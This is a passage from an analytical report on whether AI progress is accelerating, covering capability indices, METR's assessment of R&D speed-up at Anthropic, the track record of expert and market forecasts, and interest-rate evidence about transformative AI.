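Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fit the evidence better as explanations for the acceleration. Reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and other models by 6, and the acceleration is clearest in mathematics and programming. But developers also moved their best staff and largest budgets to reasoning models, which would have slowed progress in the others. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer arrived together, so it is unclear from the record how much each contributed.

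The ECI trend changed in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, which seems to count against reasoning as the cause. The fitting method may explain the early date. If the two fitted lines have to meet, and scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, the best fit puts the change in slope before the jump. Still, reasoning may not explain the whole change, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model without a separate reasoning stage, had already come out in June 2024.

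If benchmark choice explained the acceleration, the acceleration should disappear on tests that developers had not aimed at. WeirdML is a partial example, since it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change. *General capability* raises a related concern, that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models. Testers drop tests that have become too easy and add ones on which current models differ, often for skills that developers are working on. A fairer check would run old and new models on a private set of varied tasks written after all of them were trained.

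The hardest explanation to test is that improvements in one area increase the gains from another. In some experiments, better base models seem to gain more from reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments shows how much this effect contributed to the leading models' progress.

### One step or continuing acceleration

A single new input could raise the ECI's growth rate once and permanently, as one design with a steeper scaling curve does. Compounding reinforcement should keep raising the growth rate. The ECI has followed a straight line since September 2024, which fits a new input better than compounding reinforcement, but the evidence is only suggestive.

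One reason is that a curve can look much like a straight line over two years. If progress sped up steadily from 10 ECI points a year to 18 over that time, it would add 28 points, the same as a constant 14 a year. Halfway through, it would be only 2 points below the straight line. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, so the uncertainty in individual scores could hide an 80% acceleration.

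Slower growth in new chip capacity may also have offset reinforcement, and progress might otherwise have kept accelerating. The ECI's scale is disputed and could also make a curved trend look straight.

A new input may raise growth only temporarily. If the one-time catch-up in compute for reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, ECI growth should fall back towards 8 points a year once the catch-up ends. If growth stays at 14 points a year or rises, feedback becomes a more plausible explanation, though another new input could also keep growth high.

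### A possible second acceleration at Anthropic

Evidence of a second acceleration appeared in November 2026. Four METR researchers, including Cunningham and Whitfill, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

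METR's public case for acceleration rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos and the rate didn't change lastingly. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

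METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people. If so, the research loop already has a substantial effect, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). But doubling the pace does not make the loop self-sustaining, because AI assistance could double the rate of progress once without raising it further.

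METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it adds other companies' models to Anthropic's. Anthropic may have been catching up. If the industry's best model improves by 15 points in a year and Anthropic closes a 10-point gap in that time, Anthropic gains 25 points, 1.7 times the industry's pace, even though the best model is improving no faster than before. METR also considers that other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

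Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's caveats. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

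Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check when it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Globaia, the newsletter *Scheme* argues that a one-time jump fits the results as well as a feedback loop does. *Scheme* estimates that if the jump came from one larger training run, the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR's finding on training compute counts against that explanation, but the public has to take that finding largely on trust.

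The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend to the whole industry. If several more releases kept up a rate of around 29 points a year, the acceleration would be unlikely to be just a brief jump. The rate would have to keep rising to show compounding.

### No comparable record for robots

Robotics seems to have no long-run measure like the ECI or METR's time horizon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports results from RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The gain between Fable versions is large, but the benchmark is recent and simulated, so it cannot show whether robots now improve faster than they did in 2020.

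The ECI's method would be hard to apply to robots because it relies on results from different models on the same tests. Researchers can run an old language model on new questions, but a robot policy often works with only one kind of arm, gripper and camera. To repeat a test from 2018, a laboratory may need the original robot and objects as well as the policy.

Researchers could start such a record by testing new policies every year on the same few standard robots and tasks. They would also need to record how much human help each robot received, since a policy that succeeds 95% of the time with an operator nearby may be less useful than one that succeeds 90% of the time alone. Without such a record, nobody can check whether cheaper robots, simulation and better models have together accelerated robotics progress.

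## Forecasts by experts, markets and the public against outcomes

A forecast based on the overall trend already includes the past effects of inputs reinforcing each other, so only new or stronger reinforcement can push AI progress beyond the forecast. This is the main objection to the claim that these inputs make AI progress faster than forecast.

If these forecasters updated often, even growing reinforcement would surprise them only mildly. In the earlier example with the 0.2xy term, someone who predicted each year's growth from the previous year's would find output 26% higher than expected in both the second and third years. Reinforcement would show up as a run of misses in the same direction.

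A forecast built from one input at a time can go wrong by more. To check whether a missed interaction is to blame, one can split the error:

surprise in output = sum of (elasticity × surprise in input) + remainder,

with every surprise measured in logarithms. Suppose a forecaster expects compute and output both to grow threefold, but compute grows fourfold and output sixfold. Output is then twice the forecast. If output normally rises in proportion to compute, the extra compute explains a factor of 1.33 and leaves a factor of 1.5.

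| Inputs | Output | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | Above forecast | Interaction, a new method or a wrong elasticity |
| Above forecast | Above forecast | Investment or prices |
| Above forecast | As forecast | Diminishing returns or a bottleneck |

To apply the test, one needs forecasts of both inputs and outputs, preferably from the same people.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

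Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

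All four outcomes depended on the same advances in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

The superforecasters had underestimated the inputs too. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median forecast was $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, and 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Epoch AI's estimates had passed both figures by 2023. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people post and update forecasts, expected about $128 million for the first year covered by *Most expensive AI training run by year*. The question resolved at $178 million.

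Multiplying the superforecasters' two medians gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run by the end of 2024. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before the tournament closed, but did not announce it until afterwards. The multiplication is crude, but it shows that the superforecasters expected little growth. From 2024 onward, they expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, or grow by less than 9% a year.

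XPT forecasters also expected algorithms to improve slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress with extrapolations of past trends. For both, the forecasters' 90% interval did not overlap with the 80% interval from the trends.

The tournament therefore falls in the second row of the test, so investment and prices are the first explanations to check. Interaction might still account for some of the surprise. To find out, FRI would have needed conditional forecasts, such as the expected MATH score if the largest training run cost $180 million. It could then have separated errors in forecasting spending from errors in forecasting what that spending would achieve.

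In the same tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or another that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because the questions covered slow-moving quantities and unlikely events.

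Participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

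The long-range answers also suggest that people did not combine their views of the inputs into a view of the outcome. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would produce a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' input forecasts into an existing model of AI progress, the result was a roughly 35% chance of transformative AI by then. The superforecasters would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions. But they also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with 3.75% by 2070 because the chance can't fall when the deadline is later.

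### A forecast built from separate inputs

The model Hadshar used comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then forecast spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency separately to estimate when developers could afford that much compute. Her median date was 2050.

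Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these forecasts with later measurements that John Crox collected from Epoch AI. The expected growth in physical compute below is implied by the other two figures.

| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

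Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of her error came from her forecast for algorithms, the input she said she had spent the least time on.

That error may partly come from missing an interaction between efficiency gains and the scale of training. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much compute it took to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. That amount had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Because the target stayed the same, the study could not detect gains that appear only in larger training runs. Cotra then lowered the rate further because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a single benchmark.

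The earlier extrapolation of scale-dependent algorithms indicates roughly how much this matters. The innovations from 2017 to 2025 raised efficiency about 1.9-fold a year with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, close to the rate in Cotra's source, and about 3.3-fold a year with compute growing as it actually did, close to the measured rate. If those figures are right, the interaction between compute and algorithms accounts for roughly two thirds of her error on algorithms, on a logarithmic scale, and her downward adjustment accounts for the rest.

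This is the best candidate in the forecasting record for an interaction that forecasters missed, though it depends on extrapolating from small experiments across several orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's simpler explanation is that AlexNet's performance had become an easy target, with most of the gains already made, while progress at the frontier was faster because more remained to be found. Either way, the interaction is between compute and algorithms, and the error provides no evidence about robots or synthetic data.

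### One-year forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. 421 people answered it at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, most of whom worked in AI but were early in their careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

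| Measure | Best result before 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

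The four percentage scores were about 7 points higher than forecast on average, mostly because of Cybench and OSWorld. Some respondents had not extrapolated Cybench scores and argued only that the test was hard. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores in hacking.

Revenue was nearly double the median forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. In 2025 this group was surprised more by revenue, which pays for later inputs, than by what the models could do. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted the results no better than the rest.

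Stock-market analysts also underestimated spending. Goldman Sachs reported in late 2025 that, at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' average forecast implied that the largest technology companies would raise capital spending by about 20%. Spending rose by more than 50% each year, so it ended up at least a quarter higher than forecast.

If spending was well above forecasts while benchmark scores were only a little above them, 2025 looks more like the third row of the test than the first. Keeping capability near its expected path may have taken more money than forecast. This is evidence against strong reinforcement, but it is weak because different people made the two sets of forecasts and much of the 2025 spending bought chips that developers had not yet used to train a released model.

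### The expert panel and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which regularly collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts expect much faster progress than the public does, but slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Experts and superforecasters mostly agree, but where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

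Experts predicted more AI use than the public did on two of the questions, neither of which can be scored yet. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public's median was 12%.

The wording of a question can change what an answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of progress by then. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. FRI corrected the report after readers objected, according to a discussion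 under its *Introducing LEAP*.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), covers a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If so, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. FRI's demanding standard for AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation. FRI also asked about METR's time horizon, but those forecasts may be hard to score because METR's tasks have become too short for the best models.

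The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The survey also covered data-centre construction and company valuations, so once the outcomes are known, it should allow a better comparison of forecast accuracy on inputs and outputs than the 2022 tournament did.

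Published dates for AGI can shift by decades without any such test. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022 using the same wording, and the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task stayed close to 2060. When it repeated the survey in 2023, the date was 2047. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, and that the response rate was 17%. Some differences between surveys may come from who answered.

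The public sometimes expects faster progress than experts do. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, the median American adult expected human-level AI in about five years, far sooner than most experts did. People can still expect AI to change driving and office work slowly, perhaps because they imagine different things when they read "human-level AI".

In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. That score covers all the resolved questions, so it does not show whether they were too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025. Only about 0.6% did, though this low level of concern is not a forecast of AI progress.

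### Forecasts that expected too much

Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence that forecasters systematically overestimated or underestimated progress, though people tend to remember the forecasts that AI beat. The analysis compared each outcome with the probability distribution that forecasters had given. If forecasts are unbiased and express the right amount of uncertainty, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. The outcomes were consistent with this pattern, and the largest misses followed no clear pattern.

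Several well-known forecasts have also moved later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988, based on the computing power of the brain, that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. On Metaculus, the expected date for a "weakly general" AI was around 2026 for much of 2023 and had moved to 2028 by mid-2026. That question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, so part of the delay may be because nobody has run the tests.

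*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, their follow-up for the AI Futures Project, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places two years ahead would take just over three years.

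The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year. Faulty tests in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that, among 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a score above 84% may have required models to pass faulty tests.

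Forecasts about robots and driverless cars have a worse record. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. In the 2016 survey by AI Impacts, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. Ten years after the survey, the robots in the 96-robot experiment folded T-shirts reliably, but only in a prepared setting.

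Forecasts of humanoid sales have been more accurate so far, at least over short periods. In early 2025 Bank of America expected companies to ship 18,000 humanoids that year. The research firm IDC later counted about 18,000 and its competitor Omdia about 13,000, so the forecast was either accurate or nearly 40% too high. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that shipments would exceed 250,000 in 2030, mostly for industrial work. Reaching that from the 2025 counts would require shipments to grow by 70% to 80% a year and demand to shift from mainly research and shows to factories.

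Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests that a computer can score, as well as investment in AI, and to overestimate AI's progress in the physical world. If the four inputs were reinforcing each other and speeding up progress everywhere AI is used, forecasts for robots should have been too low as well. The pattern fits better with one or two fast-improving inputs plus bottlenecks.

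### What interest rates can reveal

Investors rarely publish a date for AGI, but the prices they pay may contain one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base their method on the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth of consumption.

Here ρ measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer them a higher interest rate. Either belief should therefore raise long-term rates.

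Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, and consumption normally grows by 2% a year, so the real rate is 3%. Suppose also that investors think AI might, in 15 years, either raise growth to 20% a year or cause human extinction. The 30-year real rate depends on how likely they think these outcomes are.

| Chance of transformative AI | 30-year rate if it brings fast growth | 30-year rate if it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
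| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.33% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.09% | 5.31% |

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are good evidence that investors were not confident of an imminent transformation. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors saw a 10% chance of one, because government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy can easily move rates by a third of a percentage point. The table also shows that even a clear rise in rates could mean investors expected either abundance or extinction.

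Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For instance, if AI mostly brought new medical treatments, people might save more now to afford them later, and interest rates could fall.

Changes in interest rates around specific news avoid some of these problems, because government borrowing seldom changes on the day a company releases a model. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, October 2025) reported that yields on 10- to 30-year US government bonds typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in its title and included the abstract, which reported that yields stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, the lower yields meant investors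 had come to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both.

The newer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), makes that answer less certain. It examines 30 model releases by four companies from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, but mostly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI according to a crowdsourced forecast. If investors had simply been disappointed by the models, yields should have fallen around the bad news instead. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

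*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall in yields a puzzle, since theory predicts a rise. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the fall has to mean lower growth expectations. Under the assumptions in the table above, very different changes in belief could each lower the 30-year rate by 0.1 percentage points.

| Change in investors' beliefs | Size needed |
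|---|---|
| Slower average growth of consumption | 0.1 points a year |
| Lower chance of extinction within 30 years | about 3 points |
| More uncertainty about average growth | standard deviation rises from 0 to about 0.8 points |

Uncertainty lowers the interest rate because cautious people save more when the future could turn out badly. An investor who thinks a new model makes both a boom and mass unemployment more likely might therefore buy bonds after good news about AI.

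None of these prices can show whether chips, data, reinforcement learning and robots strengthen each other's effects. A bond yield combines every belief about future consumption into one number. A chip maker's share price is more closely tied to one input, chips, but it also depends on competition and profit margins, and it would rise just as much if customers spent more for reasons unrelated to any such interaction.

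### Forecasts that included feedback

A few forecasters have modelled some of the feedback explicitly. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to let AI speed up the research behind its own chips and algorithms. This moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. When Crox replaced the model's assumptions about inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, the date moved to 2030. Correcting ordinary growth rates therefore moved the forecast by 13 years, compared with ten for adding feedback.

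*Takeoff speeds update*, which also revises Davidson's model, explains the error similarly. The original model assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but it has recently grown about 12-fold a year. AI had automated little research in those years, so the feedback that Davidson added cannot be the main source of the unpredicted growth. The model's forecast date for AGI has not yet been tested.

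*AI 2027* also relied on AI speeding up AI research, but it erred in the opposite direction, predicting too much progress for its first year. GATE, which also models investment and the wider economy, has no comparable record. Epoch AI has said the model still needs calibrating with real-world data before its predictions are realistic. None of the three treats synthetic data, reinforcement learning and robot experience as separate inputs that reinforce one another, so nobody has yet tested a forecast of the full claim about these inputs and cheaper compute.

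Forecasters who built feedback into their forecast were still surprised. After grading *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s, both later than the scenario had depicted. Later in 2026, METR's findings about Anthropic surprised Lifland and his colleagues by suggesting faster progress than they had expected.
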